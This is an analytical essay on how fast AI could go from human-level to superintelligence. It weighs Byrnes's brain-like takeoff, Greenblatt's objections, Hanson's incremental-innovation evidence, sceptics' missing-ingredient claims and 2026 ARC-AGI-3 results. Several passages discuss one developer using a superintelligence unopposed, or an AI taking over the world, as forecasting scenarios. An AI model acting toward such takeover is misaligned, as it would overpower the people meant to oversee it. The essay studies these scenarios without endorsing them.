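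Byrnes expects that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first brain-like system that does something clearly impressive to superintelligence. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* puts the same transition at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the transition would take at most about two years of calendar time and could happen within a single training run.

Byrnes's main reason for believing in a core is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, and people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes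 takes this as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

Byrnes argues that these insights could be simple and still undiscovered, because simple inventions can come very late, such as wheels on suitcases, and many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Byrnes expects people to make the discovery, with language models helping only as search engines and programming tools do.

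Byrnes thinks the path after the first impressive system will be short because of how brains learn. Language models are useful early because they imitate people, but Byrnes thinks imitation also keeps them near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI has to work things out for itself, as the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language worked out a grammar that nobody had taught them. Byrnes expects it to look useless for most of its development. By the time it can do intellectual work that language models cannot, it will already be able to figure out unfamiliar things, which is the hard part. Developers can then add neurons, run it faster, and make copies that pool what they learn.

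A slower takeoff would need an obstacle that keeps an already impressive system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes cannot think of one. Developers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about self-improvement, which Byrnes thinks could shorten the takeoff but isn't necessary for it. In his view, by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it has already passed the disputed part of the takeoff.

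### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt's main point is that a clumsy version of any method comes before a good one and needs far more compute. The first brain-like AI to match top experts might use a thousand times as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime, in which case only someone with a large data centre could train it. Greenblatt therefore expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone, including a small team, can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

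*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOPs, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. It argues partly from evolution, which has tried out designs for intelligent circuits for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages. It says researchers have since rediscovered those solutions, so a dramatically better one is unlikely. This is a reason to doubt that an algorithm far better than the brain's exists, but Byrnes's argument requires only one as good as the brain's, and he disputes that researchers have found it.

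Greenblatt also argues that a simple core doesn't imply a short path. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years of research to develop. Go doesn't support a short path either, since programs took many years to pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level (two standard deviations above the median player) to strongly superhuman play (7.5 above). For AI in general, Greenblatt expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute without better algorithms.

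Finally, Greenblatt expects developers to combine early brain-like methods with imitation of human data, because that gives results sooner. The new approach would then enter the existing trend gradually. Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. For example, someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand can ask what it means, and she would learn less if she reflexively repeated the words instead. Byrnes expects any mixture to be no better than a language model. Such a mixture wouldn't count against the prediction, which covers only what happens after a system does impressive things that language models can't.

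Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were fairly good before a new method surpassed them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests a future very different from a breakthrough in a basement. Language models would automate much human work first, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

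Another commenter disputed the premise that a partial core does little. Evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, developers might build an early general AI after finding a few of them and still need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a system with a few of the parts would work badly and impress nobody. A third commenter added that people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. The steam engine developed from cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

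Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends heavily on its starting point. It leaves out all the work needed to reach the first impressive system, which Byrnes expects to be most of the work. As language models improve, a brain-like AI also has to be more capable to count as impressive, so the remaining distance to superintelligence shrinks by definition. That makes the forecast easier to satisfy but less important, because the brain-like AI would then appear in a world already full of strong AI. Byrnes still expects it to overpower that world.

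Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that, before a better-resourced group builds powerful AI, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. For a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress, Greenblatt's estimate is 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% before extreme superintelligence. Greenblatt also treats the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, since it was expected on that view and not on Yudkowsky's, but thinks it should shift the odds by only about a factor of two. Byrnes has not changed position, and in a July 2026 note attributes the long series of small improvements in language models largely to their reliance on data and compute, which Byrnes says a brain-like AI would not share.

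### Where a single insight is needed

Very little in Yudkowsky's or Byrnes's argument requires a single insight. Yudkowsky names three ways a runaway could begin, and only the first is an insight: a basic breakthrough, a population of self-modifying programs under selection, or someone running existing algorithms on unprecedented amounts of compute. A compact core can also consist of several ideas, and Byrnes's forecast would still hold with twenty, provided that developers had nearly all of them before the system impressed anyone. A partial core does little only if its parts are nearly useless separately, which can be true even if each part is small. Gains across all domains require the finished system to be general, which doesn't depend on how its makers divided up the work.

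The claim that one developer gets far ahead depends on a short path from the first impressive result to superintelligence. A team of thirty can do thirty person-years of work in a year. If a second team reaches the first impressive result six months after the leader and works at the same pace, it also finishes six months later, and the leader has those six months to use its superintelligence unopposed. The leader may finish a two-week path before the second team knows there is anything to copy, but a ten-year path gives a rival plenty of time to catch up, however brilliant the original idea was.

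A single insight mainly helps explain why only one team is on the path at all. It also makes that team's position fragile, because one idea is easier to leak than twenty ideas and the experience of making them work together. Byrnes also estimates that little compute is needed, and expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. The first team therefore could not rely on a shortage of chips to hold the others back.

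## The case that progress is the sum of many small improvements

Robin Hanson doubts that one developer will get most of the benefit of AI, based on economists' research on innovation in general. As he reads it, this research clearly shows that most of the value usually comes from many small improvements, and AI and the rest of computer science have so far followed the same pattern. He argues that we should presume AI will continue to follow it until someone gives a good reason to think otherwise. If the pattern holds, no team is likely to leap past the rest.

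Hanson allows for exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He gives little weight to machine learning researchers who find it obvious that their field is lumpy, because such researchers often say their own project is huge and will soon do everything.

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson cited a graph of the performance of the best locomotive available at each time since about 1800. As he remembered it, the rise was not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total. He said that even big ideas tend to produce gains gradually because they usually need many small ones to make them work. A rival who hears of the big idea while its discoverers are still looking for the small ones has time to catch up.

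Hanson's view of intelligence fits the idea that progress comes from many small improvements. He thinks most of the value in tools comes from specialised ones, and expects a mind to be a large collection of tools that are not fully general. Large language models are hard to reconcile with this view of intelligence, since a single model can write code, translate and answer questions about law. They are less of a problem for the claim about innovation, which concerns the size of advances rather than how many things one system can do. Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks much too long, but the forecast was about the speed of progress, not the size of each advance.

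### Oil refineries and rayon plants

One of the classic studies behind Hanson's claim is about oil refining. Crude oil contains heavy molecules that sell cheaply, and refiners "crack" them into lighter ones to make petrol. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, followed nine successful cracking processes, the first of which went into use in 1913. He divided the history of each process into an alpha phase, which ends with the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, in which refiners improve the process until a better one replaces it. For four of the processes, he worked out how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital refiners used for every 100,000 ton-miles of transport. The figures for labour are:

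| Process | Hours of labour in the first commercial plant | Hours of labour after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | No figure |
| Fluid catalytic cracking | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Two of the three new processes at first needed slightly more labour than the improved version of the old one. From 1913 to 1955, the labour needed fell 140-fold. Improving existing processes reduced it about 34-fold (the product of the gains within each row), and replacing them accounts for the remaining factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, improvement accounts for roughly 70% of the reduction in labour. It also accounts for nearly all of the fourfold reduction in raw material, but only about half of the reduction in capital. Enos concluded that, by almost any measure except originality, the improvements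 made to the early processes were "as significant as the innovations themselves".

Enos counted three kinds of improvement: larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries, and growing skill in running the equipment. A larger plant is more like a bigger computer than like a small insight, so we cannot tell from his figures how much improvement came from small ideas alone. He also chose only processes that succeeded. Nobody could have improved fluid cracking before someone invented it, so any split of the credit between an invention and its refinements is partly a convention.

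Later work on refining supports the same conclusion. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid cracking was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. It fulfilled its promise through fifty years of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994) compared the present value of first inventions and later changes in refining, and found higher returns from the later changes. Economists usually cite Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) for its finding that minor technical changes cut costs at DuPont's rayon plants more than major ones did. Both industries run large plants for decades, which gives engineers unusually good opportunities to make small improvements.

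Oil refining also offers some evidence about how long technical leads last. Standard Oil of Indiana owned the Burton process and licensed it sparingly, so other firms looked for alternatives. Three inventors had each thought of a continuous version by 1909, and within a few years of 1920 the industry had four major continuous processes. The French inventor Eugene Houdry later spent years and a fortune developing the first practical process to use a catalyst. A group of oil companies without rights to it set out to develop a process that his patents didn't cover, and had fluid cracking running within six years.

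Neither big idea gave its owner lasting control of the industry, but each kept its owner ahead for years. In Enos's sample, inventions took an average of eleven years to reach first commercial use, which gave competitors plenty of warning. A new AI training method doesn't require building a refinery, so its owner can use it much sooner, but rivals who learn of it can also copy it much sooner. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with oil whether the owner or its rivals gain more from the faster pace.

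### Bursts in product catalogues and AI benchmarks

More recent data look less smooth. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million catalogue entries for electronic components to follow 29 capabilities. For each one, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, and counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Nearly 78% of episodes of substantial advance lasted one year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first gain accounted for 79% of the total improvement on average, compared with 33% under steady growth.

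Part of that difference arises because each window begins with a large gain by definition, so the first year would tend to supply more than a third of the total even if gains came at random. The catalogues also don't show how many ideas went into a jump, and a manufacturer can put hundreds of small improvements into one new generation of chips. The study is better evidence that narrow measures of technology jump than that single insights cause the jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the next advance in a larger set of 204 capabilities. Adding data on competitors and product mix to the history of past advances did not improve their forecasts.

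*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies records in AI and eight other domains, including superconductors, protein structures and Formula 1 racing. Its AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. In all nine domains, new records came in short bursts separated by long periods without any. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one. This is some of the best support for Hanson's presumption that AI is typical, although it covers the timing of records, not their size.

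Yin and Wang explain the pattern with a model that has two kinds of attempt. A radical attempt replaces every component of a solution with a new random one, while an incremental attempt tries to improve one component of the current best solution. After n attempts, the number of records from incremental attempts grows roughly as n/ln n, while the number from radical attempts grows as ln n. If people make equal numbers of both kinds of attempt, incremental records outnumber radical ones by more than a hundred to one after 10,000 attempts.

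This does not show that incremental work supplies most of the improvement. For simplicity, Yin and Wang assume that radical attempts vary more in quality than accumulated refinements do, so radical attempts that set records, though rare, can do so by a large margin. Their model fits the data with almost any mixture of the two kinds, so we cannot use the data to determine how common radical attempts are in AI.

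### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether recent machine learning is unusually lumpy. Important papers tend to attract more citations, so a field that owes its progress to a few huge advances should have its citations concentrated on fewer papers.

Fields differ in how much their researchers cite, so the test first divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 5, as does a paper with 10 citations in a field that averages 2. In most disciplines these scores follow nearly the same curve, which is close to lognormal (the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve). Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its curve would look clearly different. He predicted that it would not, even for the most recent years. He did not run the test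 himself, and nobody seems to have published a result for the past decade of machine learning.

A few days after proposing the citation argument, Hanson added a possible objection. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best papers in a slow field and a revolutionary one would then get similar numbers of citations, and all fields would have the same citation distribution even if the sizes of their advances differed greatly. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence before accepting it.

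The usual explanation of the curve makes the objection more plausible than Hanson suggests. Papers attract citations partly because they already have many, and this alone can produce a very uneven distribution even if all the papers are equally good. The similarity between fields could therefore mean that all fields are equally lumpy, or that citation counts are bad at detecting lumpiness. We could check by applying the test to a field that certainly had a large advance, such as superconductor research after YBCO. If its curve looks ordinary too, then an ordinary curve for machine learning is only weak evidence about how lumpy progress in machine learning is.

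Citations also miss advances that firms keep secret. Hanson replied that people who call machine learning lumpy usually point to published results, so published results are enough to test their claim. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero, but it is less helpful for predicting whether one developer will pull ahead, because an advance that gives a firm a long lead is likely to be unpublished. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

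### Small advances and heavy tails

Data on patents and inventions fit Hanson's conclusion less well. The economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff reported in 2000 that the most valuable tenth of the inventions in their samples earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Even among the successful cracking processes, Enos roughly estimated that the innovators' returns ranged from about $4 million to at least $300 million. Distributions like these have heavy tails.

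Most advances can be small even if a few hold much of the value. Suppose a field makes 1,000 advances, of which 990 are worth 1 unit each and ten are worth 100 units each. Then 99% of the advances are small, but the other ten hold just over half of the total value.

With a lognormal distribution, too, most advances can be small whether the largest ones hold a little of the total value or a lot. If the natural logarithms of the values have a standard deviation of 1, about 69% of advances are worth less than the average and the top 1% hold 9% of the total. If the standard deviation is 2, about 84% are worth less than the average and the top 1% hold 37%. Hanson told AI Impacts that most papers have few citations and that the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total, but only the second claim is evidence about whether a field is lumpy.

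Even a heavy-tailed distribution of value doesn't necessarily give one team a commanding lead. In the example with ten big advances, each holds only about 5% of the value, and a different team might find each one. If one advance were worth 1,000 units and the other 999 were worth 1 unit each, the big advance would hold half of the value, and one team could own it. A team would need something like that second case to gain a runaway lead. The top tenth of inventions holds about the same share of the value in both cases, so that share can't be used to distinguish them.

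Patent values also measure money rather than technical progress. An owner earns more from an invention when the market is large and the law keeps competitors out, so a modest improvement to a popular product can earn more than a deep idea with few buyers. Enos found no positive relation between inventors' earnings and those of the firms that applied their inventions. For AI, we want to know how much each advance improved the systems, which researchers have begun to measure for language models.

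### Why crowded fields leave few large gains

Hanson's argument relies on past averages, and Paul Christiano offers a reason to expect them to hold for AI. In the 2021 exchange, he observed that making anything valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the more valuable something is, the more people work on it. With thousands of well-funded people looking for improvements, they should find the large, easy ones early.

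Christiano applied this to Go. Before DeepMind took an interest, few people were trying to build strong Go programs, so a well-funded team could advance a long way in one jump. He predicted that progress in machine learning as a whole would become less jumpy as the field grew. Grace and colleagues' survey of past jumps lends this some support, since secondary product features jumped far more often than the features buyers mainly wanted.

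Christiano also expects a worse version of any important invention to come before the one that matters. Solar panels, digital computers and cars were all at first worse than what they replaced. In a large field, people notice a new technology and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. An observer can then plot the progress of both and see roughly when the faster-improving one will pull ahead. Christiano thinks the atomic bomb is about as abrupt as a technology can plausibly get, and even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

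Yudkowsky agreed that important inventions often take a lot of work, but thought Christiano's conclusion also requires several developers to have already spent billions and benefited a lot from it. A project might need 20 or even 200 people, and core research teams often work badly with more than 50, so extra money does not always buy extra progress. There may also be no earlier system that does a useful part of the job.

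In an online discussion of the exchange, one critic suggested that Christiano had cause and effect the wrong way round, and that a field can be crowded because its progress is granular. Many people join a field full of small, profitable improvements because ordinary researchers can make progress in it, whereas few people can contribute to a field that depends on a few great discoveries. If so, the crowd in AI shows that there are many small improvements to find today, but it doesn't rule out a great discovery as well.

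A smooth trend does not prove that the ideas behind it are small, either. Another participant recalled the chip designer Jim Keller's account of Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Keller said that engineers kept the trend going with a series of separate techniques, each of which worked for a while before they needed a new one. A field may need regular large ideas just to keep improving at its usual rate.

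### The Wright brothers

Both sides cite the Wright brothers as evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brothers' earlier machines did not fly under power at all. The change to powered flight was abrupt, and a very small team made it. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered to the world, and that by then aviation was an industry. He thought so few people competed with the Wrights because their invention was worth so little at first.

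The evidence from aviation supports Christiano's view of economic effects. The Wrights solved a problem no one else had solved, but this did not let them dominate transport or anything larger. Yudkowsky is right that a small group can be the first to do something new. The two disagree about how much the first version of general AI will be able to do. Its makers will need years of improvements and a great deal of help if it resembles the first aeroplane, but they may need neither if it can already do the work of its own engineers.

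The critic who questioned the role of crowds also used the Wright brothers to challenge the idea of a crowded field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many more were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. Whether the Wrights surprised a crowded field therefore depends on how one defines the field. Similarly, if a small group used some unknown "Technology X" to build an AI that took over the world, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not, so the theory still held. The theory makes no predictions if its defenders can redefine the field like this to fit any outcome.

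One reply was that progress in narrow fields is naturally jumpier, because surprises average out only across many fields, and that judging whether a developer could outgrow the rest of the world requires looking at the whole economy rather than one product. The critic accepted the point about averages but said that the method of averaging matters. For example, the Manhattan Project might look like a modest advance when averaged over all military technology, yet it had an enormous effect.

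It is better to draw the field's boundary before the event. Another gradualist in the discussion offered a version of the theory that could be proved wrong. In this version, Technology X would first appear in a poor form, without causing billions of dollars' worth of effects, and would then improve faster than existing AI. At least three years before AI transformed the world, an outsider could extend the two trends and predict that Technology X would reach that point first. This version would be wrong if a small group went from an unknown method to world-changing AI in six months, wherever one drew the boundary.

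Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, doubted that the history of technology could settle the question. Someone in 1800 who heard that a new kind of physics would make city-destroying bombs possible could have learned little about their power from the history of ships and buildings, because that power depended on how the bombs worked. Similarly, Bensinger thought that the effect of the first general AI will depend on what general reasoning can do, and that our only example of general reasoning is humans, who took over the planet.

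Rohin Shah answered that history is still the right place to start. If about one technology in twenty has had a sudden and large effect, he would begin with a 5% chance that AI will, and adjust it as he learned how AI works. New physics would have been a good reason to raise the estimate for bombs. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, because he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

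## The claim that general AI still needs a missing ingredient

Shah saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb. Several well-known researchers think something comparable is still to come. They say present AI lacks a capability or principle that more scale and refinement won't supply. If they are right, someone may still make a very large advance, even if most recent advances have been small.

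A missing ingredient alone would not put one developer far ahead. It would also have to be one thing, or a few things that one team can find together, and that team would have to keep it from rivals for long enough to matter. Many people believe that something is missing without believing that the other two conditions hold.

### What researchers say is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI needs world models. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of the AI's own actions, so the AI can compare plans before acting. LeCun wants it to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, because text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company devoted to this work. A convincing sign of success would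 be a robot that, after watching a modest amount of video, could find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen and do something useful there.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks AI models fall short because they stop learning. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after release, and Sutton puts such models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, a former student, discuss Oak Lab, the company they founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. A known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns a new one, but Sutton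 calls this "totally curable". If Oak Lab succeeds, an agent should keep getting better at a job for months without its developer retraining it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, was more hopeful. In June 2026 Patel still argued, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that developers throw away their most valuable data. They are betting instead that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills that make up for whatever else the models lack.

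Despite this gap, Patel thinks language models are a necessary stage on the way to something better. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) summarises his answer to Sutton, which compares models trained on human text to fossil fuels in this respect. Patel sees no sharp line between imitation learning and reinforcement learning, so he thinks a model trained by imitation is a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

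Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is unreliable generalisation. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A model can do very well on hard programming tests, yet fix one bug by introducing another, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected a new age of research with much bigger computers. If somebody solves the generalisation problem, models' test scores should become a much better guide to how useful they are.

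The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, so he wants hybrid systems. Someone who has grasped the rule for multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from examples may fail on numbers unlike those it has seen. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first general AI may still come from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

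François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, cares more about how efficiently a system learns new skills than about what it can already do. More practice can raise a score on a known task, so his puzzles use rules that the test-taker hasn't seen before. Of all the sceptics, Chollet has offered the clearest test of whether AI has the missing ingredient, and AI has now largely passed it.

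### How much more data models need than people

Patel's argument about sample efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) is the most quantitative. Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as many as a person takes in if the model trains on 10 trillion, and a million times as many if it trains on 200 trillion.

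Patel suspects that AI has improved mostly because developers have supplied more and better data, and that models have barely improved at learning from each example. Hundreds of experts may write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

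One reply is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When a developer splits a compute budget between N and D to minimize the loss, the N term is β/α times as large as the D term. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so its D term could be 1 + β/α times as large for the same loss. It could therefore reach that loss with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 8.5 times less. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far below 50,000.

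The algebra is right, but it compares models with the same loss. People are much worse than language models at guessing the next word of a web page, so nobody knows which loss corresponds to human ability. The formula shows that size alone won't let a model predict text equally well from the amount of text a child reads, but it is much weaker evidence about how much data a brain-sized model would need to learn a job.

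Evolution might also have done some of our training. Patel points out that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome could encode good settings for learning, but it doesn't have room for much of what a trained model has stored. Counting everything we see and feel would raise a person's total data to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people take in far less and are just as intelligent.

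The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that several ordinary causes account for most of the difference. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours already has nearly two decades of experience with moving objects. In a 2018 experiment the essay describes, Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game. People could finish the original in under two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the disguised version.

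Developers have also had little reason to economise on data while new text was cheap. Simply showing a model the same text four times works almost as well as giving it four times as much text. Better methods can reduce the need for data further. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beats the human average on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, though it still struggles with games that rarely give a reward. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training. Both programs use world models, so LeCun's ingredient already exists in narrow forms. A driverless car may need so much data partly because its onboard model has to be small. A Tesla's computer has room for perhaps 32 billion parameters, compared with around 150 trillion synapses in the brain.

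Steven Byrnes, whose brain-like paradigm an earlier section described, replied in the comments that the brain still does better when the comparison is made fair. He imagines giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then thirty hours in a car. He says it would not drive like a person, and that if it did, the driverless car companies would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what they have been doing.

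The essay's author thought there was about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and the model would need over a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer. The author agreed that human-like learning still requires a few new algorithmic ideas, but expected them to resemble existing ones and to use more compute.

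So a gap remains, but much of the million-fold figure comes from comparing an experienced learner with a blank one. A new learning algorithm would therefore have a smaller gap to close. Much commercial work may not need such an algorithm. Patel notes that a model can apply what it learned across billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can pay for itself. Patel moved to a much shorter forecast in November 2026 despite models' poor sample efficiency.

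### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The third version of Chollet's test puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan how to achieve it. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%.

By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the later results:

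| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | Under 1% | No figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No figure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the changes.

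That is a large gain from what amounts to better note-keeping. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, can only be half right to credit the surrounding software (the "harness"), because scores on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, and the models must have improved a great deal for that to happen. The adapted setup seems to have removed a memory problem. On the standard setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum took the score from 38.6% to 62.7%, while on the adapted setup the model scored over 98% at either level.

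ARC Prize also noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. This looks a lot like the world models LeCun wants and the symbols Marcus wants, yet it appeared in a language model that nobody had publicly redesigned around either idea. OpenAI could have had an undisclosed insight, but Anthropic's and Google's models also reached high scores by the end of the year, so any such insight was either unnecessary or didn't stay secret for long.

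We know more about how the entrants to the 2026 ARC Prize competition got their scores, because they had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available language model. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable code to files, which remain when the model's working text fills up and has to start afresh. Frieder also compressed the model, trained a small helper to speed up its output, and used reinforcement learning on records of earlier attempts. Frieder judges that no single component explains the result. The work that turned the language model into a top entry was granular, though the model itself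 could still owe its quality to a big idea.

Agents that write and test programs are arguably the hybrids that Marcus asked for. Case and Danger tried a purer version in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their symbolic program, which has no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest with 24.03%, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The symbolic program therefore helped, but the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal, so the improvement was modest compared with others that year.

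Some entrants have worked directly on learning from less data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on a gaming card, and the model scored 44% on the first version of the test and 7% on the second. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch later scored 35.69% on the second version. This is quick progress on Patel's problem with present methods, although only in the very narrow domain of coloured-grid puzzles.

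The ARC-AGI-3 results should count heavily against anyone who said that language models could not cope with novelty, but they count less against Sutton and Patel. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That is one kind of efficiency, but the measure doesn't include how much data the model was trained on. The games are also short, so a model that keeps good notes during a game has not shown that it could get better at an office job over a year.

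Faisal reports that the test's makers are preparing a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. The series has always aimed to measure whatever gap is left, though one could call this moving the goalposts. The gap is smaller than it was. The test's makers cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, as a sign that AI can now work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally.

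### Would a new paradigm break the trend?

Some gaps that sceptics pointed to have closed without the change they thought necessary. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text alone, even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that writing a correct sentence about a table isn't the same as being able to handle one, and robots do still lag behind. But that would make his own example a poor test of what he meant.

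In his essay, Alexander grants for the sake of argument the sceptics' premise that general AI needs a new paradigm, and asks how new it would have to be. His list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and long written reasoning in 2024. He estimates the wait for the next one with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally large successor, so the rule gives a 50% chance of one within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

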